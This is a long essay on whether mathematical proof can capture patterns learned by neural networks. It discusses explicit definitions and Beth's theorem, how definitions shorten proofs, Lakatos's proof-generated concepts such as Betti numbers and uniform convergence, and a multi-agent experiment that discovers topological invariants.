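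Someone who knows only that a project ended in a proof could easily place too much trust in the network that inspired the theorem. The signature theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, but it does not imply that the network is right about any particular knot. The evidence for that is still the network's record on unseen knots, and Duede says that such evidence typically falls short of what most disciplines require as justification.

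### Where the meaning of "vocabulary" shifts

The first step is true of a finished proof. However, Weatherall and Wolfson point out that mathematicians also use "proof" for the practice of producing one, which includes writing definitions, making conjectures and developing techniques. That practice can supply concepts nobody had at the start. Even in a finished proof, the content of a sentence can go beyond what its author had in mind, as the consequences of the signature theorem for Dehn surgery show.

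As the third step claims, training does not produce a sentence. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, goes further, saying that the rules and representations in a neural network are spread across its parameters and "impossible to describe explicitly". Duede points out that a network is fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, because anyone can inspect every weight, but that we lack an interpretation of those weights that a person could follow. So the third step is false if it means that no sentence could specify the function exactly, since a very long sentence could list the weights.

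The main flaw is in the move from the second step to the conclusion. The second step is true of the foundational vocabulary, the few undefined terms and logical symbols of a formal system. But that vocabulary places almost no limit on what people can express, because they can keep adding definitions. If "concepts they already hold" meant concepts definable from the foundational vocabulary, the conclusion would allow proof to reach everything mathematicians have ever stated, along with endlessly many things that nobody has named.

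The conclusion threatens proof only if it is about the published or the grasped vocabulary, and the second step supports neither version. Natural slope, for example, was new to the published vocabulary, but its definition used only older terms. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes it as a new composite concept, but says that the resulting conjecture is expressible in "traditional mathematical language".

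The second step shows even less about the grasped vocabulary, because a term can have a correct definition that nobody understands. Avigad notes that students can handle cardinal numbers well without ever having seen their set-theoretic definition, and that someone can recite the definition of a group without understanding groups. On this account, understanding a concept consists of having abilities such as recognising examples and applying the relevant theorems, and a formal definition does not give anyone those abilities.

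The argument therefore equivocates, starting from a fact about how formal sentences are built and ending with a claim about what people understand. The difference matters for the Birch Test, whose interpretability condition has changed. The 2024 version required a result to be precise to a human mathematician and indistinguishable from a colleague's. *Mathematics* (2025), another of Yang-Hui He's essays, requires it to be meaningful to a human expert. By 2026 it only had to be concrete enough to state as a conjecture. A conjecture in strange but well-defined new terms would pass the 2026 version, might fail the 2025 version and would probably fail the 2024 version.

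To avoid the equivocation, the sceptic has to defend the fourth step separately, and the word "already" in that step is ambiguous. If it means "by the time they write the sentence", the step is nearly trivial, because anyone who has just worked out and defined a new concept has that concept. If it means "before they encountered the pattern", the step is a substantial claim about people, and there is evidence against it. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. The experiment shows that people can learn concepts from a machine, although chess players do not have to write theorems.

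An experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that a lack of evidence can be mistaken for a lack of mathematical vocabulary. They gave two AI agents the same predictions from a trained model and asked each to write a mathematical rule for the task the model had learned. The second agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers replaced the output of one component of the model, but it received no new mathematical terms. On 249 unseen pairs of examples, the first agent's rule worked for both examples in 174 pairs, and the second agent's rule did so in 214.

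### What people can write, read and recognise

The best defence of the fourth step appeals to human limits rather than to any claim about what a formal language can express. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, but warn that the description could be very long. They compare this to having no word for "house" and needing to describe one every time.

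Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured how long such descriptions can get in mathematics. Their simplest example is the number 999, which takes 999 symbols to write as a sum of ones but only 27 with names for ten and a hundred (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). They also compared the length of each entry in Mathlib, Lean's library, with its length after every defined term is expanded into primitive symbols. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions. For the longest entry it reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

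Definitions can thus be eliminated in principle, but nobody could write out or read the result. The statements a person can work with depend on the definitions that person has learned. The original argument lacked this connection between sentences and the concepts a person grasps.

The same measurements also support the other side. Written entries stay about the same length however many layers of definitions they rest on, so a limit on how long a sentence people can read does not limit how deep its content can go. The sceptic must therefore make the stronger claim that some learned patterns would have no manageable description even after people had added a reasonable number of new terms.

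Aksenov and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that such cases could exist. They model a piece of formal mathematics as a string of symbols and a definition as a name for a block of symbols. If the order of the symbols does not matter, a few well-chosen names shorten every long string enormously. If order does matter, some strings shrink by no more than a constant factor, even with fairly many names, because there are far fewer short expressions than long strings. For example, a two-letter alphabet has about 10³⁰ strings of 100 letters. With 1,000 named blocks and the two letters, one can write only about 10²⁷ expressions of nine symbols or fewer. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be written that briefly, whichever blocks get names.

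They infer that human mathematics is a thin, compressible part of all formal mathematics. If so, a learned pattern could lie outside it, though the inference doesn't show that trained networks learn such patterns. The strings are a toy model, and Mathlib contains only mathematics that people chose to write down, so one would expect it to be compressible. Both knot formulas were short and did about as well as networks with thousands of weights.

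Translation can also lose part of a pattern. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes a method for finding mathematical constructions with neural networks and then certifying them exactly. It starts from the hypothesis that the best representation for discovery need not be the best one for proof. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* describes one tool for moving between the two. Networks called KANs learn curves in one variable, which a researcher can read off and "snap" to a symbolic form. If a learned curve is close to a sine wave but not equal to one, snapping it to a sine discards the difference, which might be noise or a part of the pattern that has no standard name.

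With these repairs, the fourth step becomes the claim that people can work only with sentences of manageable length, in terms they have learned, and can learn only so many new terms. This claim is plausible, but it makes the limit a matter of degree and lets it move as people learn. It also no longer ties proof to the vocabulary that existed before the network found the pattern.

### Stating, finding and understanding

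The conclusion that proof reaches only what people can already name could mean that nothing else can be stated, that nothing else can be found, or that nothing else can be understood. Different replies apply to each interpretation.

The argument is wrong about what can be stated in a formal language. Mathematicians can define new terms, and they can state theorems about the network itself because its weights specify a definite function. Only the practical point about length remains.

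The claim about what people can find is harder to dismiss, because a language can express a statement that no search will ever reach. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure that joins every pair of available propositions with "and", then repeats this with the results. Ignoring small factors, ten propositions become a hundred, then 10,000, then 100 million. All of these are provable if the original ten are, but almost none is worth reading, and existing concepts help people decide where to look.

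Existing mathematical concepts also affect what a network can find, because people use them to choose the data they give it. Buzzard describes attempts to predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Networks did poorly when given the coefficients of the curve's equation. When researchers instead gave them a few hundred coefficients of an associated object called a modular form, accuracy rose to well over 90%. Number theorists had established the link between curves and modular forms long before anyone trained the networks.

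The reply about finding is that searching for a proof can produce concepts, and that machines can propose them too. Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for an autonomous discovery system include an open-ended mathematical language and the ability to propose new definitions. The system must also give reasons for the results it selects, though not necessarily in natural language.

Neither a new definition nor a theorem about the network guarantees that anyone will understand the pattern. For example, Hewitt and colleagues train a new word to stand for a language model's concept of a good response. People can use the word in prompts and study its effects without yet knowing what the concept includes. To answer the claim about understanding, one must show that people can acquire the missing abilities, as the chess grandmasters did. That claim is the most plausible version of the conclusion, but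 it does the least to weaken proof as a test of truth, because a person who does not understand a theorem's terms can still have good reason to believe it is true if a reliable checker has verified its proof.

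## The reply that mathematicians define new concepts

The most direct reply to the sceptic is that mathematicians can define new terms. If a learned pattern involves an unnamed quantity, someone can write down a rule for it, name it and prove theorems about it, as happened with natural slope. Such a rule is an explicit definition, which introduces a new term as shorthand for an expression in existing terms. It needs no evidence, and the only proof it sometimes needs is that the expression picks out exactly one thing. According to *Lean Census* (2026), 57% of the definitions in Mathlib have fewer than three theorems about them, so a term can enter the library with very little known about it.

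If mathematicians can extend their vocabulary in this way, the sceptic's boundary moves whenever somebody writes a definition. How much this strengthens the reply depends on what a definition adds, which logicians have worked out precisely.

### Two conditions on a definition

Belnap (1993), in *On Rigorous Definitions*, starts from the idea that a definition should explain all of a term's meaning and do nothing else. Each half gives a condition on a sentence D offered as the definition of a new term X, given a theory T in some old vocabulary.

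- Eliminability: for every sentence B that contains X, there is a sentence B′ without X such that T and D together prove that B and B′ are equivalent.
- Conservativeness: if T and D together prove a sentence that does not contain X, then T alone already proves it.

Both conditions are relative to T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) points out, so the same D can pass in one theory and fail in another. The Handbook of Metaphysics and Ontology's *Definition II* (1991) gives an example of failure. The theory has one operation, ∘, and one axiom, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. Defining a new symbol e by the equation x ∘ e = x implies that there is some y with x ∘ y = x for every x, a statement that does not mention e. The axiom alone cannot prove this statement, since addition on the positive integers satisfies the axiom, but no positive integer y satisfies x + y =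 x.

Belnap calls this smuggling in an assertion under cover of a definition. He gives the example of the astronomer Le Verrier, who defined "Vulcan" as the planet responsible for certain anomalies, though no such planet existed. A mathematician would make the same mistake by naming "the invariant that controls the volume formula's errors" before showing that exactly one such invariant exists.

Most everyday mathematical terms meet both conditions. Consider a short theorem about positive whole numbers:

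If p is prime and even, then p = 2.

"Even" means that p = 2 × j for some j. "Prime" means that p is not 1 and that whenever p = d × k, d is either 1 or p. Replacing both words with their definitions gives:

If p is not 1, and d is 1 or p whenever p = d × k, and p = 2 × j for some j, then p = 2.

The proof carries over too. In the original terms, p is even, so it is 2 times something. Since p is prime, 2 must be 1 or p, and 2 is not 1, so p = 2. In the expanded version, p = 2 × j, so taking d = 2 and k = j in the second condition shows that 2 is 1 or p, and p = 2 follows as before. One could also replace "2" with "1 + 1". A person who had never heard of prime numbers could check every step of the expanded proof.

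### Beth's theorem

Mathematicians can also introduce a term by stating axioms for it instead of an explicit definition. For example, they could introduce subtraction on the integers with the single axiom y + (x − y) = x. This axiom fixes the meaning of subtraction completely. Any two operations that satisfied it would give the same answer for every x and y, because adding y to either answer gives x. Subtraction also has an explicit definition in terms of addition: x − y = z exactly when x = y + z.

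The logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that such a definition always exists in first-order logic, where "for every" and "there is" range over the objects a theory is about, such as numbers, but not over sets or properties of those objects. An interpretation of a theory consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each term that together make the axioms true. Suppose the axioms fix the meaning of X, so that any two interpretations with the same objects and the same meanings for the old terms also give X the same meaning. Then the axioms prove that X is equivalent to some expression in the old terms. That expression is an explicit definition of X, even if nobody has written it down. *Synthesizing Nested Relational Queries from Implicit Specifications* (2022) notes that a program can extract the definition from a proof that the axioms fix the meaning, and can do so in polynomial time,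 meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the proof's length.

Conversely, to show that a term cannot be defined from older ones, one can find two interpretations that agree on the old terms but disagree on the new one. This is called Padoa's method. The Handbook of Metaphysics and Ontology applies it to a theory of preference with two relations, indifference and strict preference. Let the objects be 1 and 2, each indifferent only to itself. In one interpretation 1 ranks above 2, and in the other 2 ranks above 1. The facts about indifference are the same in both, so nobody can define strict preference from indifference alone.

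Beth's theorem fails in second-order logic, where "for every" can also range over sets of objects. This is only a limited problem, because mathematicians can state nearly all ordinary mathematics in standard set theory, a first-order theory whose objects are sets.

### The dilemma about new terms

The sceptic can turn these results into a dilemma. If a new term has an explicit definition, then every sentence containing it has an equivalent in the old terms, and adding it doesn't let us prove anything new in those terms. The sceptic will say that the theorems about natural slope were always theorems about λ and μ, so proof has still not gone beyond the old vocabulary. If the new term has no explicit definition, it does let people say new things, but its meaning then comes from axioms, and a proof shows only that a theorem follows from them.

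"The number of" is a well-known example of a term that comes with axioms. Hume's Principle introduces it with the axiom that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one. Second-order logic with this principle is enough to derive all of ordinary arithmetic. The principle is not conservative, because for any n it proves that at least n objects exist. The philosopher George Boolos found another principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. A proof checker would accept correct derivations from either one, so mathematicians need some other reason to choose between them.

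Some undefinable terms cause much less trouble. Suppose someone has proved that for every number there is a larger prime. They can then introduce a symbol f and assume only that f(x) is a prime larger than x. This assumption doesn't determine whether f(10) is 11 or 13, so "f(10) = 11" has no equivalent in the old terms, and f is not eliminable. Yet any statement in the old terms that has a proof using f also has a proof without it. Logicians call f a Skolem function. Here proof does justify the axiom, because the axiom assumes only that suitable values exist, and someone has proved that they do. The objection that proof cannot validate axioms therefore applies fully only when the axioms are not conservative.

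A learned pattern does not need new axioms, because a formula that spells out the network's weights already defines it in old terms. The sceptic's remaining claim is that a theorem in newly defined terms is still a theorem in the old ones. This is true if the old terms are the foundational vocabulary, but it is equally true of theorems about primes, so it is no special problem for machine-found patterns.

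The dilemma also ignores a limit in the logic of definition. Belnap stresses that eliminability makes a term and its definition equivalent only for drawing inferences. It does not let us replace the term with its definition in a sentence such as "she was wondering whether p is prime", because a person can wonder about that without having the longer expression in mind. Evidence, interest, relevance and explanation lie largely outside the logician's notion of equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a definition can add a concept to a language without adding a proposition.

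Whitehead and Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica*, described definitions as "strictly speaking, typographical conveniences". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* also quotes them as saying that a definition may "express a notable advance". Both remarks can be true if the advance is in what people can find and read.

### What a definition changes in a search

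Asvin G. explains the value of concepts in terms of search. If a proof has ten steps and each step has a hundred possible moves, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths. An implicit concept only changes which paths a solver tries first, but an explicit one adds a move, which may replace many old ones. If a definition adds one move at every step but shortens the proof to five steps, the number of paths falls to 101⁵, or about ten billion.

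By the same arithmetic, useless definitions make a proof harder to find. If 900 of them raised the options at each step from 100 to 1,000 without shortening the proof, there would be 10³⁰ paths. Adding a definition is logically harmless, but it gives everyone who searches afterwards one more thing to consider. Good definitions are also hard to find. Aksenov and colleagues point out that checking the application of a definition is quick, whereas finding the definitions that would most shorten a body of mathematics takes a lot of computation. They leave open whether an exploring program could propose new definitions efficiently enough to guide its own search.

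The chessboard with two opposite corners missing shows that a useful term may add little in logic. Number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, and call a square white if its row and column numbers have an even sum. "White" is then eliminable. The counting argument still works with even and odd sums in place of the two colours, since the missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), both have even sums, and it is about as short. The colouring provided a reason to count something with no obvious connection to placing dominoes. Asvin G. notes that an experienced mathematician may already know to look for a quantity that every placement preserves, but still has to discover the right one for this problem.

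Königsberg had seven bridges joining four landmasses, and people wanted to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. A failed attempt showed only that one route didn't work. Euler noticed that a walker passing through a landmass uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the landmasses where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four landmasses had an odd number, with five bridges at one and three at each of the others, so no such walk exists.

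Asvin G. holds that no computation in the language of routes could have resolved the Königsberg bridge problem. Taken literally, this is too strong. Seven bridges can be put in only 5,040 orders, so a patient person could have settled the question by listing them all. But that list would not help with the next city, while Euler's count of the bridges that meet at each place works for any network. The old vocabulary could already express this count, as "the number of bridges that meet here", but it gave nobody a reason to use it.

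Notation can also affect which patterns people notice. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For example, the digits of 411 add up to 6, so 411 is divisible by 3. A child could discover this rule by looking at examples. Asvin G. observes that Roman numerals, in which 411 is CDXI, have no comparably easy pattern.

Asvin G. gives two other reasons to make concepts explicit. People can pass a named concept on to others, unlike one that exists only in a network's weights, and they can combine it with other named concepts. Both happened with natural slope, which topologists combined with results about Dehn surgery.

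The essay's remarks about machines are more dated. Asvin G. wrote that AI systems were not yet proving deep theorems and could not create a concept while working on a problem, the way Euler did. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) has since presented ten AI results that resolve or substantially advance long-standing open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits OpenAI's October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects that mathematicians who understood these ideas could put them to many other uses. So the first remark is now false and the second is doubtful, though a new idea in a proof need not be a new definition.

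### How much longer proofs become without new terms

New terms also affect whether a proof is short enough for anyone to write out or read. Logicians have exact results about proof length, and the most dramatic concern lemmas. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of statements that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow in length like a tower of powers (2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on), eventually faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

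For example, suppose that 0 has some property N, and that whenever x has N, so does x + 1. To prove without lemmas that 65,536 has N, one must apply the second fact 65,536 times. Every step is needed, because a proof that left out the step from 40,000 to 40,001 would work just as well if N were the property "is at most 40,000", which 65,536 does not have.

Now define a new property J. A number x has J if, for every number y that has N, y + 2ˣ also has N. Then 0 has J, because 2⁰ = 1. If x has J, so does x + 1, because two jumps of size 2ˣ make one jump of size 2ˣ⁺¹. Applying this lemma 16 times shows that 16 has J, so N carries over from 0 to 2¹⁶, which is 65,536.

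J behaves as N did, so the same trick works again. Say that x has K if, whenever y has J, so does y + 2ˣ. Four steps show that 4 has K. Since 0 has J, so does 2⁴ = 16, and the result about 65,536 follows. The next number in the tower is 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits. Nobody could write out the direct proof for it, but one more definition of the same kind keeps the proof with lemmas short.

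Most of the saved steps come from the lemmas rather than from the names J and K. Someone who kept the lemmas but dropped the names would have to write each property out in full. Since the definition of K mentions J twice, this would roughly double the length with each layer, a tiny increase compared with the tower. But the lemmas are about J and K, and a person without those concepts would have had no reason to state them.

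Avigad (2001) proved in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic* that removing only the definitions lengthens proofs by at most a polynomial amount in any first-order theory that proves that at least two objects exist. This is compatible with the 10¹⁰⁴ symbols that Aksenov and colleagues calculated for the longest entry in Mathlib, because they counted the result of plain substitution, which writes out a definition again wherever its term occurs.

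A cleverer rewriting avoids most of the copies. If a sentence says that a and b both have the same complicated property, one can instead write "for every x, if x is a or x is b, then x has the following property" and write the property out only once. Buss and Johnson (2010), in *The quantifier complexity of polynomial-size iterated definitions in first-order logic*, work out how many extra quantifiers (phrases like "for every x") such constructions need when definitions build on one another.

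Avigad's theorem weakens any claim that formal proofs need definitions to stay within physical limits, but it does not make the rewritten proofs readable. The variable x in the example largely replaces the defined term, since it lets the writer state a long expression once and apply it twice. A polynomial increase can also be large in practice. Squaring the length of a million-symbol proof, for example, gives a trillion symbols. Proofs would have to be kept short even with faster machines. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that even agents a billion times faster than people could not deal with proofs of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) steps.

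The corresponding question is open for propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A Frege system is a standard textbook proof system for this logic. An extended Frege system, as *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) defines it, also allows a new variable as an abbreviation for any formula. Nobody knows whether these abbreviations ever shorten proofs by more than a polynomial amount. Showing that they do would require proving that the shortest Frege proofs of some statements grow faster than any polynomial, and *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) calls proving this a major open problem.

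Progress so far has been on restricted systems. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for proofs whose lines have limited size and in which each derived line can be used only once. On 5 December 2026, *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), a page that tracks such problems, still listed the question as open even for one system weaker than Frege.

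In a much weaker system called resolution, abbreviations are known to make some proofs exponentially shorter. Each line of a resolution proof can only be a list of alternatives, such as "this domino is here, or that one is there". Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that resolution proofs of the chessboard result grow exponentially with the size of the board. With abbreviations added, resolution becomes as powerful as extended Frege and can carry out the counting argument in polynomial length. The chessboard therefore supports Asvin G.'s view especially well, because new terms allow much shorter proofs for a prover that can reason only about placements, even though all of those terms can be eliminated.

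People who write formal proofs use most of the shortening available to them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much of the possible shortening from repeated reasoning a collection of proofs achieves, and finds 73% for Mathlib and 61% for human research code. OpenAI's proofs, which the checker also accepts, achieve a smaller share than Mathlib's, even among proofs that call no automation.

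### What a proof certifies about a definition

A checker also accepts useless definitions. Someone could call a whole number "middling" if it is greater than 3 and less than 10. The term meets both of Belnap's conditions, as "prime" does, and there are theorems about it, such as that exactly six numbers are middling.

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a case from his own research in which nearly all the merit lay in the definitions. He ranks Theorem 0.5 of his preprint on Garside categories, a topic in algebra, as his second-best result. He says he knew it was true as soon as he conceived it, and that with the preliminaries in place the proof takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The preliminaries were also easy in principle, since they reworked a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that "something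 like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. In his view the real innovation was the language, especially Definitions 2.4 and 9.3.

Bessis is describing his own work, but the later use of his definitions supports his account. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, yet a 700-page book on Garside theory uses its language. Definition 9.3 was also a key ingredient in his proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field, and that theorem made his reputation. Bessis complains that by the profession's unwritten rules, definitions are "worth zero points" and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems.

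The proof of Theorem 0.5 shows that the theorem follows from the definitions as written. It would be just as valid if nobody had ever used Definition 9.3 again.

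## Concepts that arise from attempts at proof

Bessis worked out his definitions first and proved his theorem afterwards. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argues in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) that mathematicians also work in the opposite order. They try to prove a statement whose terms are still vague, the proof fails on some example, and they learn from the failure which concept they lack. If Lakatos is right, the sceptic is wrong to assume that people must have the right vocabulary before they can attempt a proof.

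Lakatos wrote his study as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. He argued against philosophers who identify mathematics with formal systems, in which definitions are only abbreviations that one can eliminate. He thought this view left out how mathematics grows.

### Euler's formula and the picture frame

The class discusses Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, and conjectures that it holds for every polyhedron, not only convex ones. Even this conjecture needed a new concept, the edge of a solid, for which Euler had to introduce a term. Descartes, who came close to the formula a century earlier, was still thinking in terms of angles and faces.

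The teacher offers a proof based on one that Cauchy published in the 1810s. The proof treats the surface of the polyhedron as if it were made of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
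3. Remove the triangles one by one, working inwards from the boundary in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil then produces a picture frame. If its corners are mitred, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0.

The class considers several responses. One pupil keeps redefining "polyhedron" to exclude each new counterexample. Another mocks this by proposing to define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would make the conjecture true but worthless. R. Baltzer, a nineteenth-century mathematician, seriously suggested much the same thing. A third pupil restricts the conjecture to convex polyhedra. This is safer, but it excludes many solids that satisfy the formula and does not explain why the frame does not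 satisfy it.

Lakatos's teacher instead asks which step of the proof fails for the frame. The first step fails, because a frame with one face removed will not stretch flat. The teacher therefore calls a polyhedron "simple" if it will stretch flat with one face removed, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra.

The next counterexample is a cube with a smaller cube on top. It is simple, but it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so V − E + F = 3. The second step fails because the exposed part of the large cube's top is a ring, and a single new edge across a ring doesn't divide it into two faces. The class adds the condition that each face must be "simply connected", meaning that any new edge across it divides it in two. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

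Lakatos calls concepts like these proof-generated. Before Cauchy's proof, nobody had a reason to classify solids by whether their punctured surfaces can be stretched flat. The new concepts also apply beyond polyhedra. A globe with a political map is not a polyhedron in the ordinary sense, but the proof works for it as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped.

### From tunnels to Betti numbers

These conditions specify when the formula holds, but not what V − E + F is for other shapes. One of the pupils extends the proof to find out. The pupil takes two polyhedra that satisfy the formula, so that their totals add up to 4, and glues them together along two separate loops of edges. This removes four faces. Each loop has as many vertices as edges, so merging the loops doesn't affect the total, and the resulting picture frame has V − E + F = 0. Gluing on another polyhedron in the same way gives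 −2. In general, a shape with g holes has V − E + F = 2 − 2g, so the theory now predicts the value for the frame, which was previously an exception.

In 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier published a formula that used the number of holes, or tunnels, through a solid, but this number is unclear when the tunnels branch. Lakatos argues that mathematicians solved this problem while trying to prove and refute the formula, not by analysing what "tunnel" means. They replaced tunnels with the connectivity of the surface, which can be measured by how many cuts it takes before the surface falls apart.

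The modern version, which mathematicians generally credit to Poincaré, uses linear algebra. It divides the surface into triangles and records the result in two matrices. The first, ∂₁, has a row for each vertex and a column for each edge, with −1 where the edge starts and +1 where it ends. The second, ∂₂, has a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, with +1 or −1 for each of the triangle's three sides. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns, and its nullity is the number of columns minus the rank.

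The nullity of ∂₁ counts the independent closed loops of edges. The rank of ∂₂ counts those that form the boundary of some patch of triangles. Their difference, the first Betti number, counts the loops that bound nothing:

b₁ = nullity(∂₁) − rank(∂₂)

The first Betti number, b₁, is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a torus, where one independent loop goes around the tube and another around the hole. The other two Betti numbers are b₀ = V − rank(∂₁), the number of separate pieces of surface, and b₂ = nullity(∂₂), the number of pieces with a consistent inside and outside.

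The columns of each matrix number its rank plus its nullity, so E = rank(∂₁) + nullity(∂₁) and F = rank(∂₂) + nullity(∂₂). Substituting these gives

V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

This quantity is the Euler characteristic, χ. For an ordinary cube it is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and for the picture frame it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, another of the class's counterexamples, has a surface in two pieces, so χ is 2 − 0 + 2 = 4.

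### Uniform convergence

The same thing happened in the theory of functions. Cauchy announced, with a proof, that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous too. Abel pointed out an exception:

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Every partial sum is continuous, but the limit is not. The limit equals φ/2 for φ between 0 and π, so it approaches π/2 as φ approaches π, but at φ = π it is 0.

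Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes the two responses. Abel restricted theorems of this kind to functions that can be written as power series, which was safe but excluded many functions for which Cauchy's theorem holds. Seidel went through Cauchy's proof to find the missing condition.

Let f be the limit and fₙ the nth function in the sequence. To show that f(x) is close to f(y) when x is close to y, the proof goes from f(x) to fₙ(x), then to fₙ(y), then to f(y). The middle step is small because fₙ is continuous, and the other two are small if n is large enough. But the same n has to work at x and at every nearby y. The powers xⁿ for x from 0 to 1 show how this can fail. They converge to 0 for every x below 1, but getting below 0.1 takes n = 22 when x is 0.9, n = 230 when x is 0.99 and n = 2,302 when x is 0.999. No single n works for every x below 1, and the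 limit jumps to 1 at x = 1. Uniform convergence is the condition that one n works for every x, and under this condition f must be continuous.

### Where this account of concepts runs out

A condition that rescues one theorem might be useless elsewhere. In a passage quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, Lakatos therefore advises mathematicians to look for the new concept in proofs of other theorems. If it lies "at the crossroads of different proofs", it is probably of basic importance. The same post warns against assuming that every case follows this pattern. It says that recent discussions of how to generalise smooth spaces, for example, were not a series of proofs and refutations. Lakatos also allows that in mature theories a proof may leave the conjecture unchanged.

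Currie objects that Lakatos cannot tell interesting ways of stretching a concept from vexatious ones. Lakatos's method allows someone to class continuous functions as polyhedra and then ask how many faces they have. The best answer Currie can find is that interesting stretching leads to significant new conjectures, and he considers this answer hardly satisfactory.

The work on knot signatures fits Lakatos's account well, because the counterexamples to the first conjecture showed what a corrected theorem had to include. The volume formula has not led to a general claim, so there has been no failed proof to learn from. Lakatos's method needs a statement to start from, even if that statement is false and uses the wrong terms.

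### An experiment with conjectures and proofs

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened without the attempts at proof. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (revised November 2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tested this by building a program that makes conjectures about surfaces and then removing parts of the program. They wanted to know whether it would arrive at the Euler characteristic and the Betti numbers, and relate them, without being given either.

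Their simplest data set consists of triangulated spheres and tori. Other data sets add Klein bottles, which have no consistent inside and outside, or surfaces in several pieces. For each surface, the program receives the dimensions, ranks and nullities of ∂₁ and ∂₂. It can combine these with addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality and the logical operations "and", "implies" and "not".

The program has two reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The conjecturing agent controls a symbolic regression program, which fits short formulas to parts of the data and then joins them into a logical statement. The sceptical agent changes how much weight each surface gets, which can bring in counterexamples. Another program translates each statement into Lean and tries to prove it from a few premises, such as the rule that rank and nullity add up to the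 number of columns.

If a proof succeeds and the statement passes some checks against triviality, the round ends, the conjecturing agent gets its largest reward, and the sceptical agent gets an equally large penalty. Otherwise the round ends after 50 statements. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements, but neither agent gets a reward for using a Betti number.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran each version for 15 rounds after training. The table gives the share of statements about spheres and tori that contained each quantity, with 95% intervals in brackets.

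| Version | Statements | Containing χ | Containing b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 410 | 2.47% (1.07–4.10) | 5.67% (4.50–7.22) |
| No reward for provability | 750 | 2.44% (1.62–3.34) | 3.24% (2.28–4.26) |
| No sceptical agent | 389 | 2.39% (0.81–4.21) | 4.63% (3.07–6.18) |
| Random noise in the proof score | 750 | 1.15% (0.51–1.78) | 1.99% (1.19–2.93) |
| Regression alone | 750 | 0% | 0% |

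Rewarding provability barely changed how often χ appeared, but b₁ appeared much more often with the reward. The researchers compare this to history, where Euler found V − E + F by looking at examples and Betti numbers came later, from efforts to explain and prove the pattern. The zeros in the last row show that b₁ is hard to find by fitting formulas alone.

The effect is real but modest, since the two intervals for b₁ only just fail to overlap. The percentages correspond to about 23 statements with the reward and 24 without it. The full system made fewer statements overall because some of its rounds ended early with a proof, so the reward raised the share of statements containing b₁ but not their number. The evidence that the sceptical agent increased the use of b₁ is weaker, because those intervals overlap a good deal. When the proof score was noisy, b₁ appeared less often than with no proof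 reward, which suggests that the feedback has to be fairly reliable to help.

### What people had already supplied

One of the statements that the full system proved about spheres and tori reads, in ordinary notation:

If nullity(∂₁) + 1 = F, then V − E + F ≠ 0.

The premises for this data set include b₂ = 1, so rank(∂₂) = F − 1. The first half therefore means that b₁ = 0, and the whole statement means that a surface with b₁ = 0 cannot have χ = 0. Aggarwal and colleagues count this as relating the two concepts. But the program never names b₁ or singles it out for later use, and only someone who already knows about Betti numbers would recognise it.

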